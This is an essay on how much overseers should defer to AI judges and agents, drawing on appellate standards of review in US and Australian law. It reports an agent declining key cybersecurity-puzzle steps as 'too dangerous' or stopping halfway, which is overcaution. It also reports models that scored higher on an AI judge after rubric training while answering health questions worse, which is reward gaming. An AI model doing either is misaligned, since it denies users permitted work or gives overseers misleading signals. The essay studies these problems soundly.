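# How much overseers should defer to AI on matters of fact and matters of taste

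## What it means to defer to an AI judgment

AI systems now make many judgments that people used to make, such as which of two answers is better or whether a piece of software works. Overseeing these systems means checking their judgments and correcting the bad ones. Nobody can check them all, so overseers decide, often implicitly, which ones to let stand. Appeal courts face a similar problem with trial judges' decisions, and they review some kinds of questions more closely than others. Whether AI overseers can do the same depends first on what an AI judgment contains, as a small case from dentistry illustrates.

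Someone asks a chatbot how to care for themselves after a tooth extraction. One of two answers recommends flossing and keeping the mouth from getting too dry, to prevent infection. The other declines to give advice and refers the person to a doctor, nurse or other professional. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this pair to 21 *AI judges*, models that score or compare the outputs of AI systems. Thirteen preferred the referral and eight preferred the advice. Of seven people who saw the same pair, four preferred the advice, two preferred the referral, and one abstained.

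The AI judges agreed almost entirely on what the two answers were like but split on which was better. Seventeen found the advice more specific, and none found the referral more specific. Sixteen found the advice more conversational. Nineteen found the referral more cautious, and nineteen found it more formal.

The quality of the dental advice is a separate question, which a reader can look up. Oxford Health's *Mouth care after surgery* tells patients to brush gently around the wound and not to rinse or spit for 24 hours. Kent Community Health's *Tooth extraction after care* (2022) explains that care is needed because a blood clot forms in the socket, and dislodging it may lead to infection or bleeding. The flossing answer mentions neither the clot nor the rinsing. Cao and colleagues note about this same pair that an answer's specificity is not evidence that its medical advice is correct.

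An *overseer* is the person or AI system that reviews an AI's judgment and can change it, such as an engineer at the company training the chatbot or a second model that audits the first. *Deference* means letting a judgment stand when the overseer has not redone it, or would have decided otherwise. An engineer who feeds ten thousand verdicts into a training run unread defers in the first way, to save labour. If the engineer reads the dental verdict, would have picked the other answer and still leaves it alone, that is deference in the second way, which means accepting that somebody else may make the choice.

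A *matter of fact* is a question with one right answer, even if it is hard to find, such as whether rinsing on the first day makes bleeding more likely. A *matter of taste* is a question with no single right answer, on which informed people can reasonably differ. "Taste" is broader here than in ordinary speech, and covers both how formal a chatbot should sound and how much risk it should run in advising a stranger about a wound. The verdict "the referral is better" is a *mixed judgment*, which requires the judge to establish facts, interpret a rule and weigh values. The rule comes from the judge's instructions. If the instructions are to choose the more helpful answer, the judge has to decide whether a referral alone counts as help at all.

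### Where people already rely on AI judgments

During training, an AI judge's scores steer what a model learns. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes using fixed rules to score tasks with verifiable solutions and AI judges to score general-purpose tasks. The judges apply criteria such as helpfulness, level of detail and the aesthetic quality of what the model makes.

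AI judges also grade finished systems. *MAM-AI* (2026) presents a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and uses an AI judge to score its open-ended answers. The developers first tested five candidate judges on 6,853 items that physicians had already marked. The physicians found the criterion met in 77% of them. GPT-5's rate was nearly 19 points lower, while the largest open models had higher rates than the physicians. A team that skipped this test would have published a score that depended heavily on which judge it picked. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) also includes work in which AI judges rate emotional support and cultural awareness, not just medical accuracy.

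Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools, report on their own work. An overseer who reads only the final answer defers to the agent on everything in the log of steps behind it. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent scored unexpectedly low on cybersecurity puzzles. When the researchers read some of the logs, they found several runs in which the agent had declined key steps, often describing them as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The low scores in those runs were therefore poor evidence about its skill. Logs are usually too long for people to read in full, so researchers increasingly have AI judges scan them, which means deferring to the judges instead.

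AI judgments also include recommendations to people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites figures of more than 40 million people a day asking ChatGPT about health, and a survey of over a thousand physicians in which 45% used the AI tool OpenEvidence for clinical queries. These users are overseers in the sense above because they can ignore the advice. Physicians can often check it, but someone asking about a sore jaw at midnight usually can't.

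### Three kinds of training signal

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number assigned to each answer the model produces. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three sources for that number: human feedback, automatic verification and rubrics.

*Preference comparisons.* Annotators, human or AI, see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model to the picks, and train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly while staying close to its earlier behaviour. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, write as

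$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_0$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the reward, an estimate of each answer's quality. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$. This probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches one as the reward for $y_1$ increases relative to the reward for $y_0$.

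For the dental pair, the formula turns 13 votes against 8 into a reward gap of $\ln(13/8) \approx 0.49$ in favour of the referral. The human vote of 4 to 2 gives a gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ the other way. Neither gap reflects why people or models voted as they did, so a voter who thought the flossing advice was wrong has the same effect as one who simply likes caution.

The formula also assumes that every answer has a place on one scale of quality, so that a split vote means two answers lie close together on it. That assumption can fail badly when annotators hold different priorities. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and cannot concentrate, and three principles for replying: be accurate, refer to experts, reduce anxiety. Suppose there are three answers, each the best on one principle, and three annotators with these rankings:

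- accurate, then referring, then soothing
- referring, then soothing, then accurate
- soothing, then accurate, then referring

Two of the three annotators prefer the accurate answer to the referring one, two prefer the referring answer to the soothing one, and two prefer the soothing answer to the accurate one. These majorities form a cycle, so giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce them. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one each time. The cycle arises because the annotators want different things, not because they were careless, and a single scale cannot record that difference.

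In an automatic check, a program compares the AI's output with something known. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the standard examples, exact matches for mathematics and unit tests for code (small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones), and notes that the method depends on having a verifiable ground truth. *From Given to Gathered Evidence* (2026) describes a medical training run with a reference answer for each question. The model gets +1 for a set of answers that matches the reference exactly, −1 for a wrong one and −2 if the program can find no answer in the output. The program can check whether the answers match, but someone had to decide how much worse it is to give no answer than a wrong one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* makes this point more generally, noting that verifying an outcome does not determine what to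 reward.

*Written rubrics.* A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging an answer. An AI judge marks each criterion, and a formula combines the marks. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses a weighted average:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k a_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $a_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Take an invented rubric for the dental question, with weight 5 for warning against rinsing, 3 for sending the person to a professional and 2 for a conversational tone. The flossing answer satisfies only the last and scores 0.2. The referral satisfies only the middle one and scores 0.3. Swap the weights 3 and 2, and the flossing answer wins by the same margin. Every mark stayed the same, including the one purely factual mark, which both answers failed. The weights decided the winner, and whoever wrote the rubric chose the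 weights.

Rubrics have an advantage over a bare preference because an overseer can see and dispute each mark. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists verifiability among the defining properties of a rubric, meaning that evaluators can apply each criterion independently and reproducibly. Reproducible marks can still be wrong if the judges share a mistake. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rubric rewards more cautiously, as interpretable but not deterministically verifiable. It also reports that the AI judge for a small training run of 50 steps cost about $12 in total, which shows why developers find these rewards attractive.

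Developers can combine an AI judge's score with a check of the final answer. In *From Given to Gathered Evidence*, an AI judge scores the model's written reasoning on a rubric. Highly rated reasoning earns a further reward if the final answer is correct and a penalty if the answer is wrong. This is meant to stop the model from earning reward for fluent text that lacks substance.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case of this. After rubric training, a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a test built from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria for grading the replies. A model twice the size fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Another copy of an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the test, so the evidence that deference went wrong also depends partly on deferring to an AI.

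### One answer, a way to check, and a right to decide

Writers on AI training often sort tasks into "verifiable" and "non-verifiable", but the second term can confuse having no single correct answer with having no direct way to check the answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) refers to "non-verifiable tasks that lack a single correct answer", as if the two descriptions meant the same thing. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines non-verifiable domains by the lack of a direct check against ground truth, yet gives factual correctness as an example of what a rubric there might cover, so non-verifiable tasks can include matters of fact. An overseer needs to ask separately whether the question has one answer, whether the overseer can check it, and who is entitled to decide it.

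Oxford Health tells patients to brush as normal after a tooth extraction, while Liverpool University Dental Hospital's *Aftercare for Extractions and Dental Surgery* tells them to start normal brushing after 24 hours. Whether one instruction leads to meaningfully more bleeding than the other in a given group of patients is a matter of fact. But an engineer reviewing a chatbot's answer has no quick way to find out, and would find two respectable sources that disagree. A claim about which instruction leads to more bleeding is therefore a *hard-to-check claim*, meaning a claim on a matter of fact for which no easy and reliable test exists.

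Better tools can also make an answer easier to check without changing how many right answers the question has. A long proof in ordinary mathematical prose may take an expert weeks to referee. If the same theorem has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, a program can confirm it, but the theorem is a matter of fact either way. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model, uses this kind of checking in its tests of formal mathematics, counting a proof as correct only if a strict verifier accepts it.

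Disagreement is also a poor guide to whether a question is a matter of taste. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases they examined. The odds of a split were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, whereas genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable effect. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing explain only about 3% of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Still, some physicians who seem to differ in taste may only be making different guesses about the patient.

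Overseers can also mistake a matter of choice for a matter of fact because an automatic check enforces the choice reliably. In some phases of Kimi K2.5's training, once the model solves a problem often enough, it is rewarded for a correct answer only if the answer stays within a length budget. A computer can count the length without error, but the developers set the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of earlier correct answers, and no fact about the world makes one percentile the right one.

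The right to decide a question is also distinct from the ability to answer it accurately. Whether a football crossed the goal line is a matter of fact that cameras can usually establish, but the rules give the decision to the referee. Suppose an AI system could estimate the risk of lasting numbness from removing a wisdom tooth better than any surgeon. That would be a strong reason to defer to its estimate, but no reason to let it decide whether the patient should accept the risk.

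Cao and colleagues observe that improving an AI judge's perception of an answer's qualities does not specify whose standards it should follow. The AI judges in the Kimi K2.5 report follow "Kimi's internal value criteria", so the standards are the developer's. A developer may well be entitled to set the style of its own product, but it has a weaker claim to decide how much medical risk a stranger should run. A clinic that deploys the chatbot might reasonably insist on a referral every time. That policy would settle which of the two dental answers the chatbot should give, but not whether flossing helps.

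## How courts decide how closely to review a decision

In a single case, a trial judge may have to decide what a statute means, which of two witnesses to believe and how many months an offender should serve. If the losing side appeals, the appeal judges usually work from the written record and do not hear the witnesses again. They apply a *standard of review* to each question, which is a rule for how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer overturns it.

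The standard of review can decide who wins. The guide to these standards from the Ninth Circuit (2022), the federal appeals court for the western United States, cites several cases where it did. It also cites cases where the judges didn't choose a standard because every option would have led to the same result.

### Law, fact and discretion

US federal courts traditionally sort decisions into questions of law, questions of fact and matters of discretion.

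Appeal judges review questions of law *de novo*, which means they decide them afresh, with no deference to the earlier answer. In *Walker v. Fred Meyer* (2020), for instance, a man sued a retail chain over the forms it gave him before a background check. The appeal judges worked out for themselves what the Fair Credit Reporting Act required of the forms.

Findings of fact, such as the quantity of drugs in an offence or whether a witness told the truth, get *clear-error review*. Appeal judges overturn a finding only if they have a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a city in North Carolina had hired a 24-year-old man to run its recreation programme over a 39-year-old woman, the only woman among eight applicants. The trial judge found that she was the better candidate and that the men on the hiring committee were biased.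 An appeal court read the same record, weighed the two candidates' qualifications differently and reversed. The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's finding. It held that when the evidence permits two views, a judge who picks one of them has not clearly erred, even if the appeal judges would have picked the other.

Appeal judges use *abuse-of-discretion review* for matters of discretion. They overturn a choice only if the trial judge reached it improperly, for example by misreading the law, or if it falls outside the *acceptable range*, the set of answers that a reviewer should let stand. *Koon v. United States* (1996) concerned two Los Angeles police officers whom a federal jury had convicted over the beating of Rodney King. The federal Sentencing Guidelines, which set a range based on the offence and the offender's record, called for 70 to 87 months. The trial judge sentenced the officers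 to 30 months and gave five reasons for going below the range.

The Supreme Court held that such departures call for abuse-of-discretion review, and then examined each reason. It accepted that King's own conduct had helped provoke the offence, that the officers were likely targets of abuse in prison, and that they had already faced a state trial. It rejected their low risk of reoffending as a reason because the Guidelines already allowed for it, and their lost careers because any official convicted of such a crime can expect to lose a career. The justices sent the case back without having to decide whether 30 months was the right sentence.

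An appeal judge who defers to a lower court on whether a hiring committee was biased may leave an error in place. Deferring on a criminal sentence is less likely to do so, because several sentences can be proper for the same crime.

### Questions that mix law and fact

Sometimes everyone agrees on what happened and on the wording of the rule, but not on whether the facts satisfy the rule. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. This is the closest thing courts have to a *mixed judgment* such as the verdict on the two dental answers.

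In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court began by dividing such a question into parts. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java platform, which Oracle owned, into its Android phone software. A jury found that this was "fair use", which copyright law permits. Appeal judges defer to the jury on the questions of fact, which are how much code Google copied and whether the copying hurt the market for Oracle's product. Whether those facts amount to fair use is a separate question that can't be divided further.

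For this kind of remaining question, the Court followed *Village at Lakeridge* (2018), which held that the standard of review depends on "whether answering it entails primarily legal or factual work". Legal work means developing a rule that will guide later cases, while factual work means weighing evidence and judging credibility in circumstances that are unlikely to recur. According to the Ninth Circuit's summary, the Court treated fair use as primarily legal because judges created the concept and still interpret it, and their interpretations guide future cases. The justices therefore decided the ultimate question de novo, and they agreed with the jury.

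In *Lakeridge* itself, the Court treated the disputed question as mainly factual. A bankrupt company needed one group of creditors to vote for its repayment plan, and bankruptcy law excluded the votes of insiders, including the company's owner. A member of the owner's board sold the owner's claim, with a face value of $2.76 million, for $5,000 to a retired surgeon who was also her romantic partner. If he was not an insider, his vote could get the plan approved.

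The case raised three questions. What makes someone an insider is a question of law. What had happened between the couple, such as whether they lived apart and kept their money separate, is a question of fact. Whether, on those facts, they had dealt with each other as strangers would is a mixed question of law and fact. Answering this last question required close attention to one couple and one sale, and would add little to the law. The Court therefore reviewed the bankruptcy judge's answer for clear error and upheld the decision that the surgeon was not an insider.

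*Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) applied the same approach to veterans' benefits. When the evidence for and against a veteran's claim is in "approximate balance", the law requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to decide for the veteran. Two veterans with claims about post-traumatic stress disorder argued that a reviewing court should decide afresh whether the evidence had reached that point. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that clear-error review is right because applying the standard consists mostly of weighing evidence, even though its wording looks like a legal threshold. Justice Jackson's dissent relied on a separate instruction from Congress for the reviewing court to "take due account" of how the department had applied the rule, which in her view called for closer review.

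Constitutional rights are a partial exception. The Court noted in *Lakeridge* that appeal judges often decide questions about these rights de novo, even when the work is mostly factual, because those judges define the limits of a right case by case.

### Agencies' readings of the law and their findings of fact

The line between law and fact also governs how courts review government agencies, where it has recently become more important. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept an agency's reading if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that duty in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that *Chevron* deference was inconsistent with the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions (Stiglitz 2026).

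*Loper Bright* arose after a federal agency required some herring boat owners to pay for the observers who monitored their catch, at a cost it estimated at up to $710 a day. Whether the fisheries statute allows the agency to make the owners pay is a question of law. Judges must now reach their own view of it, although they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive. If the owners challenged the $710 estimate, they would be disputing a finding of fact. Courts still review those findings deferentially after *Loper Bright*, typically by checking that there is substantial evidence for them, which means enough for a reasonable mind to accept the conclusion. The ruling also still allows statutes to give an agency a choice, in which case judges check that the agency stayed within the limits of that choice and acted reasonably.

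Justice Kagan argued in dissent that many questions about a statute's meaning call for expertise that judges lack. One of her examples was when a chain of amino acids counts as a "protein" under the law on biological drugs. The majority replied that interpreting statutes is the courts' job and that experts can help them do it, an argument that rests at least as much on the courts' authority as on their skill.

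### One outcome or a range

Australian courts draw the line differently. In *Minister for Immigration and Border Protection v SZVFW* (2018), Justice Gageler of the High Court of Australia wrote that the standard of review depends on the legal criterion the first judge had to apply. If the criterion "demands a unique outcome", the appeal judges decide for themselves whether the decision was correct. If it "tolerates a range of outcomes", they step in only for the kinds of error listed in *House v The King* (1936), such as acting on a wrong principle or reaching a plainly unjust result. A criterion does not call for deference merely because applying it requires evaluation or because judges might reasonably disagree about the result.

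The case concerned a husband and wife who had applied for protection visas. They did not respond to a tribunal's letters or come to their hearing, and the tribunal went ahead without them, as the law allowed but did not require. A judge ruled that this choice was legally unreasonable. The next court up deferred to the judge's ruling because it saw the ruling as largely an evaluation.

The High Court of Australia held that the second court should have decided for itself whether the tribunal had stepped outside its range of permissible choices. That question concerned the limits of the tribunal's legal power, and Justice Gageler reasoned that such a question has only one answer. The High Court found the tribunal's choice reasonable given the couple's silence. A reviewer can therefore defer to a choice among permissible options and still decide afresh which options are permissible.

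The High Court of Australia's *Steven Moore (a pseudonym) v The King* (2024) applied the test to the admission of evidence. A woman had described an alleged assault to her mother and the police soon afterwards, and she died of unrelated causes before the trial. The law required the judge to exclude her statements if the danger of unfair prejudice to the accused outweighed their value as proof. The justices held that this question has only one correct answer, so the appeal court had to find it for itself. They accepted that reasonable minds may sometimes differ on questions of this sort.

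The same test produced deference in the High Court of Australia's *The King v HCZ* (2026). A 17-year-old had killed a woman during a burglary, and a judge in Queensland sentenced him to 14 years' detention. By default, the offender had to serve 70% of that before release, or about nine years and ten months. The judge could reduce the share to as little as 50% if he considered that there were "special circumstances". He weighed the offender's early guilty pleas, deprived childhood and signs of rehabilitation against the seriousness of the crime, and found no special circumstances. On appeal, two of three judges thought he had let the seriousness of the crime overwhelm the other factors. They cut the share to 60%, or about eight years and five months.

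In August 2026 the High Court of Australia restored the original decision. It noted that the statute refers to what the court "considers" special, that the relevant circumstances are open-ended, and that the court makes the finding together with its choice of a percentage from a broad range. The criterion therefore allowed more than one outcome. The appeal judges could replace the sentencing judge's view only if it was unreasonable or plainly unjust, and their preference for a release date 17 months earlier did not show that it was.

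The law partly decides whether a question has a unique outcome in this sense, so two countries can treat the same question differently. If a cyclist sues a driver, Australian appeal judges decide for themselves whether the driver took reasonable care, but they defer on the amount of general damages. In the United States, the Ninth Circuit lists whether established facts amount to negligence among the questions it has reviewed only for clear error, though it warns that *Lakeridge* may unsettle some of the older cases.

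A question can have only one legally correct answer without being a *matter of fact*. Deciding whether a company's conduct was unconscionable takes a value judgment, yet Australian appeal courts treat the company as either having met the legal standard or not. Justice Gageler conceded in *SZVFW* that the line between such questions and those that allow a range of answers "is not bright", but he thought it "tolerably clear and workable".

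### Judging pictures and films

Judges also face questions of taste in the everyday sense. *Bleistein v. Donaldson Lithographing* (1903) concerned three circus posters that a rival printer had copied. The lower courts refused them copyright because they were mere advertisements. Justice Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, called it "a dangerous undertaking for persons trained only to the law" to judge the worth of pictures, except within the narrowest limits. He wrote that some works of genius would not be appreciated at first, and he doubted that Goya's etchings or Manet's paintings would have been sure of protection when new. He added that judges might refuse protection to pictures that appealed to a public less educated than themselves. Holmes found that the posters qualified because they were original and had commercial value, which a court could determine without judging their merit.

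Courts can less easily avoid questions of taste in obscenity law, because the legal test itself contains them. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), jurors consider whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that a work appeals to a prurient interest in sex. They also consider whether it depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

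In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed a cinema manager's jury conviction for showing *Carnal Knowledge*, a mainstream Hollywood film. The justices accepted that what is patently offensive is essentially a question of fact for the jury, but held that jurors do not have "unbridled discretion" to decide it. After watching the film themselves, they concluded that a jury could not find it patently offensive, because it had occasional nudity but no explicit sexual acts.

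*Pope v. Illinois* (1987) concerned whose standards jurors should use to judge a work's value. The trial judges had told jurors to assess the value of some magazines by how ordinary adults in Illinois would see them. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because, although community standards determine what is prurient or offensive, a work's value does not depend on how many local people accept it. Jurors should have considered whether a reasonable person would find serious value in the magazines. The Court corrected the test but did not decide whether the magazines met it.

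Justice Scalia agreed with the result but doubted that the new question was any better. He observed that accomplished people had found art in the replica of a soup can, and he thought litigating about taste was as useless as arguing about it. His objection has merit, because a "reasonable person" standard helps when there is some agreement about what reasonable people would do, and there may be very little about art.

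### Why courts defer

These rules are based on who is better placed to answer, who has the authority to decide, whether the answer must be uniform, and how burdensome a second review would be.

Trial judges see the witnesses and take in the evidence as it arrives. In *SZVFW*, Justice Gageler noted that a transcript leaves out much of what persuades a judge, and that written reasons never list all of it. Suppose a trial judge gets 90% of yes-or-no findings right, appeal judges working from a transcript would get 85% right, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 findings, they would disagree about 220. Appeal judges who replaced every finding they disagreed with would correct 85 errors and introduce 135. If they step in only when firmly convinced that a finding is wrong, they can still catch the plainest mistakes, such as a finding that an undisputed document contradicts.

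This reason is weaker when the first judge had no such advantage. The evidence in *SZVFW* was almost all on paper, and Justice Gageler observed that an appeal court is in as good a position as the trial judge to evaluate such evidence. But US courts also apply clear-error review to findings based on documents, so the justification for it must be something other than the trial judge having seen the witnesses.

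How closely a court reviews a decision may depend on who has the authority to make it. Justice Gageler described a standard of review as an allocation of decision-making authority between the trial court and the appeal court. In *HCZ*, the law gave the judge the choice, whether or not he knew more about youth detention than the appeal judges did. An appeal judge's different view of such a matter "may be no better than the first", in the words of an earlier Australian judgment. If appeal courts replaced the first view anyway, every losing party would have a reason to appeal.

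The need for uniform rules usually counts against deference. A statute should mean the same thing in every courtroom, and it wouldn't if appeal courts accepted every trial judge's reasonable reading. In the Australian case *Warren v Coombes* (1979), the majority extended this argument to the question of whether someone took reasonable care. They acknowledged that judges often differ markedly about what a reasonable person would do, but thought appeal courts should therefore decide the question themselves, because appeal rulings should eventually make the law more consistent and predictable. Disagreement between judges can therefore support closer review as well as deference.

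Finally, a second look takes time and money. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Anderson* that redoing a trial judge's fact-finding would add little accuracy "at a huge cost in diversion of judicial resources". Delay itself can also do harm. *Monasky v. Taglieri* (2020) concerned a child's habitual residence under a treaty on international child abduction. The Ninth Circuit notes that the Supreme Court chose clear-error review partly because it speeds up appeals, and speed is a priority under the treaty.

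### Whether the standard changes what judges do

The standard of review matters less if trial judges ignore the prospect of reversal, or if appeal judges do as they like under any standard. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from criminal sentencing, because US law has changed the standard for reviewing sentences more than once.

Before the Guidelines took effect in 1987, federal judges could choose almost any sentence the statute allowed, and appeal courts barely reviewed their choices. *The Economic Perspective on Sentencing* (Fischman, 2014) describes a 1974 survey that gave 50 judges the same 20 hypothetical cases. One judge gave a defendant three years and another gave the same defendant twenty, according to Yang's draft *Inter-Judge Disparities After Booker* (2013). Critics later reported that some of the judges had treated the survey as a joke.

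The Guidelines sorted offences into 43 levels and offenders' records into six categories, and each combination gave a narrow range of months. *Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2017) cites an estimate that the difference between two typical judges then fell from 17% of the average sentence to 11%. Judges could still depart from the range. Before 2003, appeal courts reviewed those departures under the abuse-of-discretion standard from *Koon*, as *Empirical Questions and Evidence in Rita* (2007) notes. In 2003 Congress passed the PROTECT Act, which required closer, de novo review. In one case from that year, a judge in Massachusetts had sentenced a man to three months. The appeal court, using its new powers, rejected both of the judge's reasons for departing from the range and ordered the statutory maximum of 60 months.

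Fischman and Schanzenbach (2011), in *Do Standards of Review Matter?*, used changes in the standard of review as a natural experiment. If judges care about reversal, they should follow their own inclinations less when review is strict, and so differ less from one another. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents were more lenient than Republican appointees when review was deferential, but the gap narrowed significantly when review was strict. They conclude that the prospect of reversal constrains trial judges.

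The exception was judges appointed before the Guidelines existed. They were more likely to depart from the Guidelines and gave shorter sentences, and the standard of review made no significant difference to either tendency. Fischman and Schanzenbach suggest that the effect of review depends on how much a judge respects the rules that the reviewers enforce. The PROTECT Act also brought closer monitoring by Congress as well as stricter review, so the standard of review may not account for the whole change in those years. Nor does the narrower gap between judges show that their sentences became more just.

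In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court made the Guidelines advisory, and its later decisions loosened appeal courts' review of sentences. Yang studied how differences between judges changed as they gained discretion. She compared judges in the same courthouses, where cases were assigned at random, so harsher judges did not systematically receive more serious cases. Before *Booker*, being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence. After two further decisions in 2007, *Kimbrough* and *Gall*, it added 5.3 months.

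Cohen and Yang studied more than 500,000 defendants and found a similar pattern in racial gaps. Compared with Democratic appointees in the same courts, Republican appointees gave Black defendants longer sentences relative to similar defendants of other races. The difference averaged 3.0 months over the whole period and 4.8 months after *Booker*, about double the level before the ruling. *Booker* loosened the sentencing rules as well as the review of them, so neither study isolates the effect of the standard of review.

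Dobbins (2020), in *Changing Standards of Review*, examined one type of case in which the standard had changed and found that the reversal rate did not shift. He suggests that standards mostly reflect a shared understanding of each institution's role, so new wording has little effect unless that understanding also changes.

His finding is compatible with the sentencing study, because trial judges can adapt before anyone appeals. Suppose that, under deferential review, judges depart from the Guidelines in 200 of 1,000 cases and appeal courts overturn 20 of those departures. Under strict review, judges who fear reversal depart in only 100 cases, and appeal courts overturn 10. The reversal rate is 10% under both standards, even though judges depart half as often under strict review. Judges can also adapt by basing a decision on findings of fact, which are harder to overturn. A steady reversal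 rate is therefore weak evidence that the standard of review has no effect.

A trial judge's chance of reversal depends partly on which appeal judges hear the case, as well as on the standard they are supposed to apply. In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2025) analysed more than 400,000 cases that federal appeal courts decided between 1985 and 2020. They found that political alignment between appeal judges and the trial judge increasingly influences whether the appeal judges reverse the decision.

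## Which of the courts' reasons for deference apply to AI

When courts decide how much to defer, they consider who is better placed to judge the question, who has the authority to decide it, whether answers must be uniform, and what resources a second review would take. These considerations depend on how courts work, so an overseer should check whether each one applies to an AI before relying on it.

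### Who is better placed

A trial judge can see a witness hesitate, but the appeal judges cannot observe that moment later. Most AI judgments rest on evidence that an overseer can still examine. The AI judges that compared the two dental answers saw only text, and an overseer can read the same text, swap the order of the answers and run the judges again. South Dakota's Supreme Court once applied the same reasoning to human judges. As one of its judges recalled in *First Nat. Bank of Biwabik, MN v. Bank of Lemmon*, the court used to review the facts afresh when the trial judge had worked only from affidavits or depositions, but it stopped when the state adopted the federal clear-error rule.

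An agent that acts on a live website may leave only a log, so its evidence is harder to re-examine. A model can also give a different answer when it is run again. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), a case about a dog left in a hot car, a dissenting judge in Washington, D.C., asked ChatGPT whether it was common knowledge that the heat would harm the dog. According to the Daily Journal, the majority also used ChatGPT, to show that its answers were inconsistent.

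Even when the evidence is open to everyone, an AI may read far more of it than its overseer can. Judicature describes a test of generative AI on the record of a challenge to a Texas election law, which included about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. At two minutes a page, a person would need about four working weeks to read the transcript alone, so an overseer can check any given page but doesn't have time to check them all.

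An AI may also be better at the task. In *Anderson v City of Bessemer City, North Carolina*, the Supreme Court noted that trial judges gain expertise by finding facts regularly. With an AI, overseers can measure expertise directly. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave 952 test questions to GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, and to people recruited online. The questions included tests of specialist knowledge, understanding long documents and detecting deception. The model got 68.9% right, while the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The model's lead was uneven, though, and the people did slightly better on one of the deception tests.

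Hübert (2019), in *Getting Their Way*, uses a formal model to show that an appeal court can have good reason to defer even to a biased trial judge, because the trial judge has information the appeal court lacks. An AI judge known to prefer long answers might likewise deserve some deference on whether a long answer is correct, if it has read material the overseer hasn't.

### Who gave the AI the choice

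The Australian judge who declined to shorten a young offender's time in detention got his discretion from a statute. An AI judge has only the discretion it gets from someone such as the developer who writes its rubric or the user who asks it for a recommendation. These people can give it only the choices that are theirs to make, so a developer can't give it a patient's decision about whether to risk a numb lip.

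Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on how the US Congress delegates power to agencies. Congress must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and must be especially explicit on questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that, with similarly clear guidance, an AI could propose when a company must run full safety evaluations, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. By this standard, telling an AI judge to "pick the better answer" is poor delegation, because it gives the judge no guidance on what to value.

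When Congress gives an agency broad discretion, courts generally defer more to the agency. Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, argue that courts should look more closely if the agency then uses AI to exercise that discretion. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant migrant teenagers who arrive without their parents. Officials must weigh how restrictive the shelters should be, how quickly to release the girls to relatives and what reproductive health care to offer. Orbea and Froude object partly that AI systems make things up. That objection weakens as the systems become more reliable, but greater accuracy wouldn't change the fact that Congress gave the decision to officials.

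### One habit repeated across many cases

A single model is more likely than a thousand trial judges to read a rule consistently, but it can be consistently wrong. Suppose many caseworkers wrongly refuse 5% of benefit claims, each for different reasons, and a model wrongly refuses 5% because it misreads one medical condition. The error rate is the same, but the model refuses everyone with that condition, and applying again won't help them. The Regulatory Review's *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* describes an algorithm in Arkansas that cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems".

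Repetition also makes each correction more valuable. An appeal court that corrects a trial judge's finding of fact usually helps only the parties to that case, whereas an overseer who corrects a model's reading of a rule improves every later case, so it can be worth checking a sample much more carefully than any single case would justify. If a particular error affects one case in a thousand, a reviewer who reads 3,000 random cases has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

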